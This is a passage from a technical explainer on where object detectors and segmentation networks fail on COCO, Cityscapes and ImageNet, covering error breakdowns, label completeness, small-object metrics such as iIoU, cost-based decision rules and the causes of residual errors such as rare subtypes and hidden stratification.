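If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the system should keep every box with a probability above 0.05.

This rule assumes that a detector's confidence in a box matches the probability that the box is right, which is truer of some detectors than others. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and the share of boxes that are right. On COCO, the gap was about 1 percentage point for RT-DETR-L and 10 for YOLOv8-L, both fast detectors. A correction fitted on labelled images reduced both gaps to below 0.2 points. Without such a correction, a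 confidence of 0.5 corresponds to different probabilities of being right in different detectors, so a designer has to set the threshold from each detector's own results on held-out images.

### Sorting the lost points by kind of error

TIDE, a program by Bolya and colleagues, sorts a detector's errors into six kinds and measures how much each kind lowers the AP. It corrects all the errors of one kind, recomputes the AP and records the gain. The last column below gives the gains for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2017 with an AP of 61.7 on COCO at an overlap threshold of 0.50.

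| Kind of error | Definition | Repair | AP gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | overlap of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | correct the class | 3.3 |
| Location | right class, overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | move the box onto the object | 6.2 |
| Both | wrong class, overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | delete the box | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | right class and place, but a more confident box has the object | delete the box | 0.2 |
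| Background | overlap below 0.1 with every object | delete the box | 4.1 |
| Missed | an object without a box that no class or location error explains | drop the object from the count | 7.0 |

The six gains add up to only 22.0 of the 38.3 missing points, because repairing several kinds of error at once helps more than the separate repairs suggest. COCO's own analysis tool keeps each repair in place while making the next, so its figures always add up to 100. Bolya and colleagues show that this method exaggerates whichever errors the tool repairs last, because deleting ten false alarms raises precision much more when 20 are left than when 200 are. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of the class and background repairs, the share attributed to background errors fell sharply.

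Missed objects lowered Mask R-CNN's AP more than any other error at the loose threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, its AP dropped to 12.0, and fixing location errors would have added 55.1 points, compared with 4.9 for missed objects. COCO's headline score averages over both ends of this range, so it depends heavily on how precise the boxes are. HTC, which won the 2018 COCO challenge, lost the fewest points to missed objects of the seven detectors tested but the second most to background errors.

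TIDE's "missed" category leaves out some false negatives. If an object's only box is badly placed or has the wrong label, TIDE counts the error under location or class instead. Fixing all of Mask R-CNN's false negatives would gain 15.3 points, compared with 7.0 for those in the "missed" category alone. The categories also don't show what causes the errors. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors overlook objects, traces most of TIDE's location errors to the part of the detector that classifies boxes. A designer who tries to reduce location errors by improving how the detector draws boxes might therefore be working on the wrong part.

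Comparable figures for recent COCO detectors are scarce, even though TIDE needs only a detector's output file. *Frozen-DETR* (2024) breaks down the errors of a detector with and without added features from CLIP and DINOv2, two large pre-trained networks. Its figures add up to 100, so they must come from the cumulative kind of analysis that Bolya and colleagues criticise. This means the sizes of different kinds of error can't be compared with each other, but each kind can be compared roughly between the two versions. The added features cut the loss from missed objects from 4.3 points to 3.0, from background errors from 12.4 to 9.9, and from wrong classes from 9.6 to 7.7. The loss from poor location stayed at about 7, so the added features helped the detector recognise objects but not place its boxes.

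Two papers do use TIDE, but on other tasks. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) covers networks that trace each object's outline. One of them, Poly-DETR, loses only 1.8 points to wrong classes but more than 8.7 to poor location. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) covers drone images full of tiny objects. Its detector loses 10.2 points to missed objects and 6.4 to background errors, even after changes designed to find more small objects. The balance between misplaced and missed objects appears to depend a good deal on object size.

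### Loose and strict overlap, small and large objects

The best COCO detectors score about 66, but full breakdowns are easier to find for detectors that score about eight points lower. COCO counts an object as small if it covers at most 32 × 32 pixels, and as large if it covers more than 96 × 96. The first row below shows the strongest detector in *Frozen-DETR*, and the other figures come from Penquitt and colleagues. The detector Grounding DINO takes class names as text input.

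| Detector | mAP | AP at 0.50 | AP at 0.75 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-DETR | 57.6 | 75.8 | 63.2 | 41.4 | 61.7 | 74.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 74.2 | 62.6 | 40.1 | 61.1 | 72.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 70.6 | 56.8 | 33.6 | 57.0 | 70.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 34.3 | 57.1 | 68.7 |

Frozen-DETR is 42.4 points short of a perfect score. If an overlap of 0.50 were enough for a box to count as correct, it would be 24.2 points short, so imprecise boxes account for 18.2 points, or 43% of the shortfall. The other 24.2 points come from missed objects, false alarms, wrong classes and boxes that overlap their object by less than half.

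Recall measures the share of objects a detector finds, so false alarms don't affect it. When all 100 boxes per image count, whatever their confidence, Grounding DINO matches 77.4% of objects, averaged over the classes and the ten overlap thresholds. Some of the remaining 22.6% have a box that is only slightly off, so the share without any usable box must be lower. But a working system discards low-confidence boxes, which adds misses that this figure doesn't include.

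Every detector in the table has an AP more than 30 points lower for small objects than for large ones. Part of that gap again comes from box placement. Shifting a 200-pixel square box three pixels to the left of its object still leaves an overlap of 0.97, which passes all ten thresholds, but the same shift leaves a 20-pixel box with an overlap of 0.74, which passes only five.

Fast detectors are weakest on small objects. RT-DETR-L is 3.8 points behind Frozen-DETR on large objects and 7.8 behind on small ones. Overall, fast detectors are improving. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores than earlier fast detectors of similar size, including 50.9 mAP for a version with fewer than ten million parameters.

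Some recent advances have also helped mainly with large objects. In the detector whose errors *Frozen-DETR* breaks down, adding features from CLIP and DINOv2 raised AP for large objects from 63.0 to 72.3, but for small objects only from 32.0 to 35.2. In a stronger detector, adding CLIP features raised overall AP by 0.8 points, but AP for small objects fell from 41.7 to 41.4. Much of the difference is probably because CLIP and DINOv2 receive a shrunken copy of the image, 336 or 448 pixels across, in which small objects cover very few pixels.

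### Objects missing from the labels

As on ImageNet, some of these errors are faults in the labels, but on COCO the fault is usually a missing label rather than a wrong one. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) describe the original labeling procedure in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. Annotators marked up to ten objects per class in an image, other annotators outlined them, and the remaining objects were supposed to go into crowd regions, but this often didn't happen. Some apples and donuts have no label, and some bunches of bananas have a single outline without the crowd mark.

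Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident errors of each kind and found that the label was wrong or debatable for 57 of the background errors and 32 of the location errors. The debatable cases included mannequins that could be counted as people. Missed objects have no confidence score, so the researchers drew 100 at random, and only 11 had a doubtful label. The samples are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that bad labels account for many of a detector's confident false alarms and few of its misses.

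Several teams have since revised the labels. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023) describes Sama-COCO, for which annotators revised the existing labels on all 123,287 training and validation images. Sama-COCO has more labelled objects than the original in 47 of the 80 classes, but far fewer objects of 10 × 10 pixels or less, partly because some annotators deleted small objects when told to ignore them. This makes it a poor standard for very small objects. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) scores label quality automatically and recommends human review of 25,144 COCO annotations, or 2.8%. Sama-COCO's labels score about the same as the originals on this measure.

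Singh and colleagues redrew the outlines in the validation set using Segment Anything, a network that outlines whatever a user points at, and inspected every one. They also added missing objects, mostly from LVIS, an independent and more thorough labelling of the same pictures. Their version, COCO-ReM, raises the number of validation objects from 36,781 to 40,689. All fifty networks they tested score higher on it, and the best one gains 7.7 points. The scores rise at strict overlap thresholds but hardly change at 0.50. Some rankings also change, mostly because networks that draw sharp outlines overtake those that draw coarse ones.

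These scores measure outlines, not boxes, so they can't be compared with the figures above. The separate steps are more useful than the total for understanding missed objects. Across four strong networks, better outlines raised the average score from 49.6 to 57.3, and adding objects from LVIS then lowered it to 55.6.

The more recent audit by Penquitt and colleagues focused on completeness, and detectors' scores fell. They had annotators label the 5,000 validation images from scratch. Three people in turn marked every object of a class with a point, others drew the boxes, and at least eleven voted on what each box contained. The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, to 51,487, and the number of labelled people rose from 11,004 to 16,667.

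Much of that increase comes from crowds, where the old labels covered a group with a single region. Experts who checked 600 images for unlabelled objects found that the old labels missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones 6.1%. Adding the objects the old labels missed would raise the count by about 15%, not 40%, so the experts presumably counted people inside a crowd region as labelled. The new labels also lack 3,057 boxes from the old set, and reviewers judged two thirds of those to be real objects.

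Of the 16,219 objects that the old labels lack altogether, four in five are less than 40 pixels tall. On the new labels, Grounding DINO's mAP falls from 56.9 to 52.1. Its AP for large objects barely changes, from 72.6 to 72.9, but its AP for small objects falls from 40.1 to 28.0. RT-DETR-L falls from 33.6 to 22.8 on small objects and YOLOv8-L from 34.3 to 23.4. The small-object scores fall partly because the old evaluation ignored crowd members that had no box of their own, whereas the new one requires a box for each. Even so, small-object scores on the old labels cover only the small objects that COCO's annotators chose to label.

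The ranking of the six detectors in the audit changes little. RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L, which were 0.7 points apart, swap places, as do two others that were 2.6 points apart. Detectors that were further apart keep their order.

Faulty labels also limit how high a score can go, though nobody has measured that limit well. Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, estimated a ceiling by using the best available classifier to label the contents of the reference boxes. A follow-up, *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020), puts the ceiling at 78.2 for COCO, about 12 points above today's record. But that figure depends mainly on how well classifiers of the time could recognise a cropped object, so a better classifier would raise it. Bolya and colleagues object that such estimates don't seem to allow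 for the many mislabeled examples.

### Finding the miss rate for people

A lead of five or ten mAP points is decent evidence that one detector is better than another in general, since leads of that size survived the relabelling. It is weak evidence about how well either detects people, so it is little help to a designer who needs to know how often a detector will miss a pedestrian at 40 metres. "Person" makes up 30% of COCO's labelled objects but only one eightieth of the score, so a 20-point drop in AP on people would lower mAP by only 0.25 points.

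The distance has to be converted into a size in the image. For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a person of height H at distance Z is about

h = f × H / Z

pixels tall. With f = 1,000, someone 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels tall at 50 metres. If the box is a third as wide as it is high, it drops below COCO's limit for small objects at about 31 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 2.2 seconds. At this focal length, the pedestrian at 40 metres is in the size range where detectors score worst and the labels are least complete.

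The designer can then compute the miss rate directly, as the share of labelled people in a narrow band of heights who have no matching box. The calculation uses the car's confidence threshold and an overlap threshold loose enough for braking. With 1,000 people in the band and a true miss rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.7 percentage points, or more if many of them appear in the same pictures.

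Missing labels can distort this figure much more than chance does. Suppose 1,000 people of that height are visible but only 850 are labelled. If the detector misses 85 of the labelled people, the measured miss rate is 10%. The other 150 are probably harder to see, and if the detector misses half of them, the true rate is 16%. The designer therefore needs pictures from the car's own camera in which someone has labelled every visible person, including those who are distant or half-hidden.

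## Cityscapes: what mean IoU hides about rare classes and small objects

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel instead of returning a list of objects, and the Cityscapes evaluation counts only pixels. If a network labels a pedestrian as road, the error counts as a few hundred wrong pixels rather than one missed person.

### What one missed pedestrian does to the score

Suppose the test images contain 1,000,000 pixels labelled "person", and a network completely misses a pedestrian who covers 400 of them. Those 400 pixels move from the true positives to the false negatives, so the numerator of the IoU shrinks by 400 and the denominator stays the same. The IoU for "person" falls by about 0.04 percentage points and the mean over 19 classes by about 0.002 points, which is too small to show in a table with one decimal place.

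A pedestrian who covers 400 pixels is roughly 40 pixels tall. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, that is an adult about 42 metres away. At a tenth of that distance, an adult is 400 pixels tall and covers about 40,000 pixels, with an outline roughly 1,000 pixels long. If the network draws that outline one pixel too tight all the way round, it loses about 1,000 pixels. This lowers IoU more than twice as much as missing the distant pedestrian, which loses 400 pixels.

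### Scores by class

The official results page lists each entry's IoU for every class. The first three networks below are among the leaders. PIDNet-S is a fast network, and FCN-8s is a baseline from 2015.

| Class | GEELY-ATC-SEG | VLTSeg | InternImage-H | PIDNet-S | FCN-8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 97.4 |
| Car | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| Person | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 77.1 |
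| Bicycle | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 66.8 |
| Traffic light | 81.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 60.1 |
| Rider | 80.4 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 70.3 | 51.4 |
| Pole | 76.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 47.4 |
| Mean of all 19 classes | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 65.3 |

All five networks are nearly perfect on road, including the one from 2015. The differences between them are mostly in the other classes.

Low scores can have different causes. Poles are thin, so a small shift greatly reduces their overlap with the label, as with small boxes on COCO. If a network places an eight-pixel-wide pole one pixel too far left, the prediction and the label share seven of the nine pixel columns they cover together, for an IoU of 0.78. A network could therefore find every pole and still score in the seventies.

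Riders, meaning people on bicycles or motorcycles, score about ten points below pedestrians, partly because networks confuse the two. Cityscapes also publishes a score for the two classes merged into one category, "human". ResNet-38, an early entry, scores 86.6 for person, 69.2 for rider and 87.0 for human. If it never confused the two classes, the merged score would lie between the separate ones, so some of its errors must be riders labelled as pedestrians or the reverse. This mistake is milder than labelling a rider as road, but a planner that assumes a cyclist moves at walking speed could still make unsafe decisions.

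Recent gains in mIoU have included little improvement in segmenting people. A 2021 entry from Qualcomm has an mIoU of 85.8, and the newer GEELY-ATC-SEG scores 0.9 points higher. Five classes (fence, motorcycle, train, truck and wall) account for more than nine tenths of that difference. GEELY-ATC-SEG's IoU is only 0.1 points higher for people and is 0.8 points lower for traffic lights.

Some newer papers report a separate mean for difficult classes. *Semantic Prism* compares several networks on the validation split, at an output size of 1024 by 512 pixels, and reports a second mIoU for each on thin and rare classes. SegFormer-B0, a small network, scores 71.1 overall and 61.9 on these classes. Mask2Former scores 77.9 and 71.0, and the best network in the comparison, DDP, scores 79.1 and 73.3. The gap shrinks from 9.2 points to 5.8 as the networks improve. It is wider on BDD100K, another driving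 dataset, where Semantic Prism's own network scores 62.2 overall and 50.2 on the thin and rare classes. This breakdown is still not standard in headline results. *AD-SAM* identifies pedestrians, riders, traffic signs and traffic lights as small classes that matter for safety, and its training method is partly meant to counter class imbalance, but its headline result is an mIoU of 76.27 over all classes.

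### Counting each person equally

The makers of Cityscapes foresaw the problem with small objects. Cordts, Omran and colleagues, in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, point out that IoU favours objects that cover a large part of the image, and that the size of road users varies greatly in street scenes. They therefore added a second metric, the instance-level IoU:

iIoU = iTP / (iTP + FP + iFN)

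iTP and iFN are weighted counts of true positive and false negative pixels. Each pixel's weight is the average object size in its class divided by the size of the object that contains it.

Suppose the 1,000,000 person pixels belong to 250 people, an average of 4,000 pixels each. Each pixel of the 400-pixel pedestrian then has a weight of 10, so missing that pedestrian counts as missing 4,000 pixels and lowers the iIoU by 0.4 points, ten times the drop in IoU. Missing a 40,000-pixel person lowers the iIoU by the same amount, because each of those pixels has a weight of 0.1.

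iIoU doesn't reweight false positives, because the network's output doesn't group pixels into objects and a patch wrongly labelled "person" has no annotated person whose size could set its weight. A small patch of this kind therefore barely affects iIoU either. The metric also covers only the eight classes whose objects the annotators marked individually, which leaves out poles, traffic lights and traffic signs.

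Cordts and colleagues showed how the metrics differ by shrinking the reference labels to half resolution, enlarging them again and scoring them as predictions. This hardly changed the IoU but clearly lowered the iIoU. Many networks shrink the image internally to save time and memory, so a designer who judges that shortcut by mIoU alone could easily overlook its effect on small objects.

The official results show a large gap between the two metrics:

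| Class | GEELY-ATC-SEG: IoU | GEELY-ATC-SEG: iIoU | PIDNet-S: IoU | PIDNet-S: iIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 96.8 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 89.2 |
| Person | 90.3 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| Bicycle | 82.5 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 60.9 |
| Rider | 80.4 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 46.6 |
| Truck | 86.9 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 32.3 |
| Mean of the eight classes | 88.3 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 55.0 |

Over these eight classes, PIDNet-S is about 10 points behind the leader in IoU but 19 points behind in iIoU. Fast networks, which cars need, therefore lose more accuracy on small road users than their mIoU suggests.

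The two metrics together also give a rough estimate of how much of a typical person a network finds. The weights change how the labelled pixels count but not their total, provided the average size fits the test images. IoU and iIoU then have the same denominator. If false positives and false negatives are also equal in number, the share of pixels found, averaged over people rather than over pixels, is

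average share found = 2 × iIoU / (1 + IoU)

This gives 83% for GEELY-ATC-SEG, although the network finds about 95% of all person pixels. It gives 73% for PIDNet-S. An average of 83% could mean that the network misses 17% of people completely and finds every pixel of the rest, or that it finds everyone but misses 17% of each person's pixels. The truth is presumably in between, but neither metric shows where.

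### Errors at borders

Like slightly misplaced boxes, errors along an object's outline are often harmless, and they are partly a matter of opinion. When Cordts and colleagues had two annotators label the same 30 images, the two chose the same class for 96% of the pixels, or 98% excluding pixels that either had marked as unclear. The annotators drew polygons around objects by hand, so much of the remaining disagreement is probably at the edges.

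Published figures for the share of a leading network's errors that lie at borders are hard to find, but *Semantic Prism* provides indirect evidence. Its network first produces a rough segmentation, which a second module then corrects. The correction raises pixel accuracy by 18.85 points at borders, 1.67 points inside regions and 3.67 points overall. If those two zones make up the whole image, border pixels are about 12% of it and account for about 60% of the improvement. This is weak evidence about other networks, because it covers only the errors that one module repaired and the first stage blurs borders more than most networks do.

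Even a direct measurement could mislead. A pedestrian 13 pixels wide has hardly any pixels far from a border, so if a network misses that pedestrian completely, a measurement based on distance from the border could count most of the missed pixels as border errors.

### Counting missed and invented segments

*MetaFusion* (2019), by Chan, Rottmann and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, instead counts whole segments, which are connected patches of pixels with the same class. It examines human segments, with pedestrians and riders combined, in the 500 Cityscapes validation images. A predicted segment counts as correct if even one of its pixels is correct, so an invented segment is one that contains no part of a person.

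The stronger network, with an mIoU of 75.3, missed 679 human segments and falsely predicted 774, or about 1.4 missed and 1.5 false segments per image. A weaker network, with an mIoU of 68.4, missed 839 and falsely predicted 865. The stronger network therefore scored 6.9 points higher in mIoU and missed 19% fewer segments.

Cordts and colleagues report an average of seven people per finely labelled image. Dividing 1.4 by seven would not give a miss rate, because people standing close together form one segment, while a lamp post in front of one person can split that person into two. Some of the missed segments may be slivers that no driver would notice. The networks are seven years old, and today's best networks would surely do better, but comparable counts for them are scarce.

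### Dividing by class frequency

The same group also tried to reduce the number of missed people without retraining the network. For each pixel, a segmentation network computes a probability p(y | x) for every class y, given the image x. The standard rule picks the most probable class:

predicted class = the y with the largest p(y | x)

Labelling each pixel with its most probable class minimizes the expected number of wrong pixels. It also favours common classes when the probabilities are close, because the network has learned how common each class is. In Cityscapes, road pixels outnumber person pixels by about 25 to 1.

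Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, divide each probability by the frequency p(y) of the class in the training images:

predicted class = the y with the largest p(y | x) / p(y)

By Bayes' theorem, p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y). Since p(x) is the same for every class, the new rule picks the class that makes the observed image most likely, regardless of how common that class is. If every pixel is either road or person, and road pixels are 25 times as common, the rule chooses "person" once its probability exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. The cost formula from the COCO section gives the same threshold when a missed person pixel is 25 times as costly as a false one. The rule therefore uses class frequencies in place of costs, and there is no particular reason for the two to match. *The Ethical Dilemma when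 (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) treats both rules as special cases of a general rule in which a designer sets a cost for each possible confusion. The standard rule gives every confusion the same cost, so keeping it is also a choice about costs.

The group estimates the frequencies separately for each position in the image, since people rarely appear near the top. For Cityscapes, it first merges the classes into eight broad categories. Walls, fences and poles cover about as few pixels as pedestrians, so without the merging the rule would favour them just as much.

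The first test used a Volkswagen dataset that also includes motorways and country roads, where people are rarer than in Cityscapes. On 200 test images, the new rule reduced the share of person segments that the network missed entirely from 36% to 17%. But it also increased the number of person segments the network reported from 289 to 857, while the labels contained only 368. On average, 61.1% of the pixels in a reported person segment were correct under the standard rule and 37.4% under the new one. Part of that drop occurs because the new rule also assigns uncertain border pixels to the rarer class, which widens the segments' outlines.

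*MetaFusion* applies the rule to Cityscapes. The figures below are for the stronger network:

| Decision rule | Missed human segments | Invented human segments | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 679 | 774 | 75.3 |
| Mild correction | 530 | 1,314 | 74.6 |
| Full correction | 421 | 3,003 | 70.5 |
| Full correction with a filter | 508 | 1,272 | 75.0 |

The mild correction divides by 0.1 + 0.9 × p(y) instead of p(y), which limits the boost for very rare classes. It finds 149 more segments than the standard rule but adds 540 false alarms, or 3.6 for each extra segment found. The full correction finds another 109 segments but adds another 1,689 false alarms, or 15.5 for each. It still misses 421 segments, 62% of those the standard rule missed, because the network's probability for "human" was too low for the correction to help.

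The filter is a second model that examines each segment found only by the corrected rule and discards likely false alarms. Chan and colleagues present this combination as the better trade-off, and for the weaker network it clearly is. For the stronger network, it has only a small advantage over the mild correction, with 22 fewer missed segments and 42 fewer false ones. They explain that the stronger network is more confident, so the corrected rule produces fewer extra segments for the filter to learn from. If that holds generally, the filter may help today's networks even less.

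With the filter, the network misses 25% fewer human segments than under the standard rule, but its mIoU is 0.3 points lower, so it would rank lower on a leaderboard. It also produces 498 more false alarms, and whether it is safer on the road depends on how the car responds to them.

### Errors in the Cityscapes labels

Some of the "invented" people may be real people whom the annotators overlooked. Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, developed a way to search for such cases. They define a label error as a segment that should be in the reference labels, given what the image shows, but isn't there. This covers both overlooked objects and objects with the wrong class. The search has four steps:

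1. Train a network and run it on images that it hasn't seen.
2. Collect the predicted segments that have little or no overlap with a labelled segment of the same class.
3. Use a second model to estimate, from the segment's shape and the network's uncertainty, how likely each of these predictions is to be correct.
4. Have a person check those with a high estimate.

To test the method, Rottmann and Reese deleted labels of people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from Cityscapes and from scenes made with CARLA, a driving simulator. The method recovered most of the deleted labels without raising too many false alarms. They then used it to search for real label errors in four datasets, including Cityscapes. Depending on the dataset, 47.5% to 67.5% of the flagged segments they checked were label errors. Many of a detector's confident false alarms on COCO also had doubtful labels.

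The percentages are shares of the flagged segments, not of all labels. Rottmann and Reese consider the Cityscapes labels high quality, with rather few errors. That is plausible, since Cordts and colleagues report that labelling and checking an image took more than an hour and a half on average. But the method can't find an object that the network and the annotators both overlooked, so it gives no upper limit on the number of errors.

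It also gives little information about the smallest objects. Rottmann and Reese deleted only labels of 500 to 10,000 pixels in their test because they considered anything smaller irrelevant. The 400-pixel pedestrian at 42 metres falls below the 500-pixel limit.

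## Why models still err on data like their training data

After relabelling, the best networks still make real mistakes on all three benchmarks. Five causes explain most of these mistakes, and a single mistake can have several causes. The usual remedy, a larger network and more training data, works better against some causes than others.

### Images that do not determine their label

Some images don't contain enough information to settle the label. Suppose that a distant pedestrian covers a few pixels, and that among all the images that look the same, 70% show a post and 30% a pedestrian. The best possible classifier answers "post" and is wrong 30% of the time. If p(y | x) is the probability of class y given image x, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

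Bayes error = the average over all images x of (1 − the largest p(y | x))

Some errors occur because the image lacks the information needed to identify what it shows. This is called irreducible error because neither a larger network nor more training images can reduce it. A sharper camera or a second sensor can reduce it by adding information to the input.

Nobody knows p(y | x) exactly, but the answers of many annotators can approximate it. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, a 2022 paper on tasks with two classes, uses these "soft labels" to estimate the lowest error any classifier could reach. If a share η of annotators choose the first class for an image, the image contributes the smaller of η and 1 − η, and the estimate is the average of these values over all images.

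The estimate can be badly wrong if the annotators work under different conditions from the people who made the original labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, with the classes merged into animals and everything else. About 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. The estimated Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing network, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same task. CIFAR-10's makers had found the images by searching for class names before shrinking them. These annotators saw only the shrunken versions, so they were less certain.

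Ushio and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the soft labels to fit one trusted label per image while preserving their order. They prove that the estimate then approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows, provided the soft labels rank the images correctly. Other corrections can produce perfectly calibrated labels and still give the wrong estimate. For example, in a set split evenly between two classes, giving every image a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated error is 50% even if the classes never look alike.

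The proof covers only two classes, so it gives no figure for ImageNet, which has 1,000. ImageNet's irreducible error is above zero, since the training set contains exact copies of some validation images with different labels. These copies can't be used to estimate this error, though. Vasudevan and colleagues infer that ImageNet's makers removed duplicates within each class but not across classes, which would leave only the copies with conflicting labels.

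### Rare subtypes with few or no training examples

A class such as "truck" contains a few common subtypes and many rare ones, including crane trucks and overturned trucks. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests a theory about such subtypes that Feldman proposed a year earlier. The theory assumes that the rare subtypes together make up a significant share of all images, and that a network can't reliably recognise a subtype without having seen an example. If there are more subtypes than training images, many will appear in the training set once or not at all.

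A subtype that makes up a fraction f of all images is missing from a training set of n images with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nf)

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. A subtype that makes up one in 1.28 million images has a 37% chance of being absent from the training set and the same chance of appearing exactly once. On average, the training set therefore misses as many of these subtypes as it covers with a single image.

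The kinds of object that appear in only one training picture also explain why networks memorise. A training algorithm can't reliably distinguish the only picture of a rare kind of truck from a picture of something else mislabelled "truck". Memorising the rare truck can help on new images, so the algorithm has to memorise both pictures to get the best accuracy.

To measure this, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, each on a random 70% of ImageNet's training images. Each image's memorisation score is the difference between two probabilities:

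memorisation = P(right on the image, if trained on it) − P(right on the image, if not)

About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered validation accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore improve accuracy more than randomly chosen ones, even though some are mislabelled.

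The researchers also found that, for 1,462 validation images (2.92%), at least one memorised training image raised the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had this effect. The strongest links were mostly between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the links were weaker, usually between similar-looking pictures that were not from the same series.

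In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, influential training images mainly helped the model classify the test images linked to them. Removing those training images lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from the linked test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

These experiments count correct answers that depend on a single training image, not errors. But many of those answers would have been wrong without that image, and some subtypes must be missing from the training set. The figures probably overstate the problem for today's best networks, which train on far more images. They may be more relevant to the smaller networks that cars use. Feldman and Zhang expect compression to limit a network's ability to memorise, which would reduce accuracy most on rare subtypes.

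### Small groups behind a good average

A group of images can also do badly when it has plenty of training examples. Training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels, so each group counts in proportion to its size. The same is true of the error rate. If group g makes up a share w of the images and has an error rate e, then

overall error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … 

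Suppose 2% of street images show wheelchair users, and a network gets 40% of those wrong and 3% of the rest. Eliminating every error on the wheelchair images would lower the overall error rate by 0.8 points. Lowering the error rate on the other images from 3% to 2% would reduce the overall rate more, by 0.98 points, because there are so many more of them. Rare classes in Cityscapes have a similar effect on the average, but the imbalance is in the number of pixels rather than images.

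Researchers in medical imaging call such failures hidden stratification, because the groups are often not recorded in the data. *Beyond Metadata*, a 2026 paper on finding them, describes systems that work well on average but fail on particular kinds of equipment, anatomy or patient. The standard remedy, GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

choose the parameters that make the largest of the group losses as small as possible

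This requires knowing which group each training image belongs to. Other methods, such as giving more weight to images that a first network got wrong, need fewer group labels, but the hard images may not form a group that matters.

*CIFA* (2026), an audit of networks that analyse faces, reports large gaps between overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst subgroup. On the UTKFace dataset, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 92.3% overall and 65.9% in its worst subgroup, while ViT-B/16, a newer design, has 93.7% and 74.2%. On the FairFace dataset, ViT-B/16 has a slightly larger gap than ResNet-50, at 21.6 points against 21.0.

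The subgroups seem to be very small, since 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and 74.19% matches 23 out of 31. Picking the lowest of many small subgroups exaggerates the gap. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest gap, which is 26 points. If the true accuracy were 92.3%, the measured accuracy on 44 images would have a standard deviation of only 4 points.

Large pretrained networks have the same weakness. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) covers two general-purpose networks trained further on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays. Performance was 5% lower on outpatients' scans, and 6% lower on scans from Fujifilm machines than on those from the best-performing manufacturer. Both networks tended to be weak on the same groups, so the data is a more likely cause than either network's design.

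### Cues that usually go with the object

A network can lower its average loss by using an object's surroundings as evidence. If nine in ten pictures of stacked dirty dishes are labeled "dishwasher", a network that predicts "dishwasher" whenever it detects such dishes will be right nine times out of ten.

Researchers often show that models rely on contextual cues by testing them on objects pasted onto new backgrounds, but these altered images no longer resemble the training data. Vasudevan and colleagues instead took unaltered ImageNet pictures that the network ViT-3B had misclassified and found the ten most similar training images for each. ViT-3B had labelled one picture "dishwasher" although no dishwasher was plausibly there. Eight of the ten similar training images showed cluttered dishes with the dishwasher out of view, so the network had been trained to link dishes with that label even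 when no dishwasher was visible.

In another picture, the network misclassified a hammer as a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, and all ten similar training images showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set is upright or outdoors, so this was also a rare subtype. The researchers found such patterns fairly often among the major errors of this kind. But similar training images don't prove that the network relied on the background. Confirming that would require changing the background and checking whether the prediction changed.

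The expert panel counted about 52 errors of this kind for ViT-3B and about 32 for the more accurate Greedy Soups. These errors fell only about as fast as the others.

When an object is blurred or tiny, its surroundings may be the best evidence of what it is, and a model that ignored them would make more errors on average. An indistinct upright shape is more likely to be a pedestrian if it is at a crossing than if it is on a motorway. But a model that has learned this is more likely to miss a pedestrian who is on a motorway.

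### How slowly error falls with more data

In many experiments, the error rate ε falls as a power of the number of training images n:

ε(n) = a × n^(−α) + ε∞

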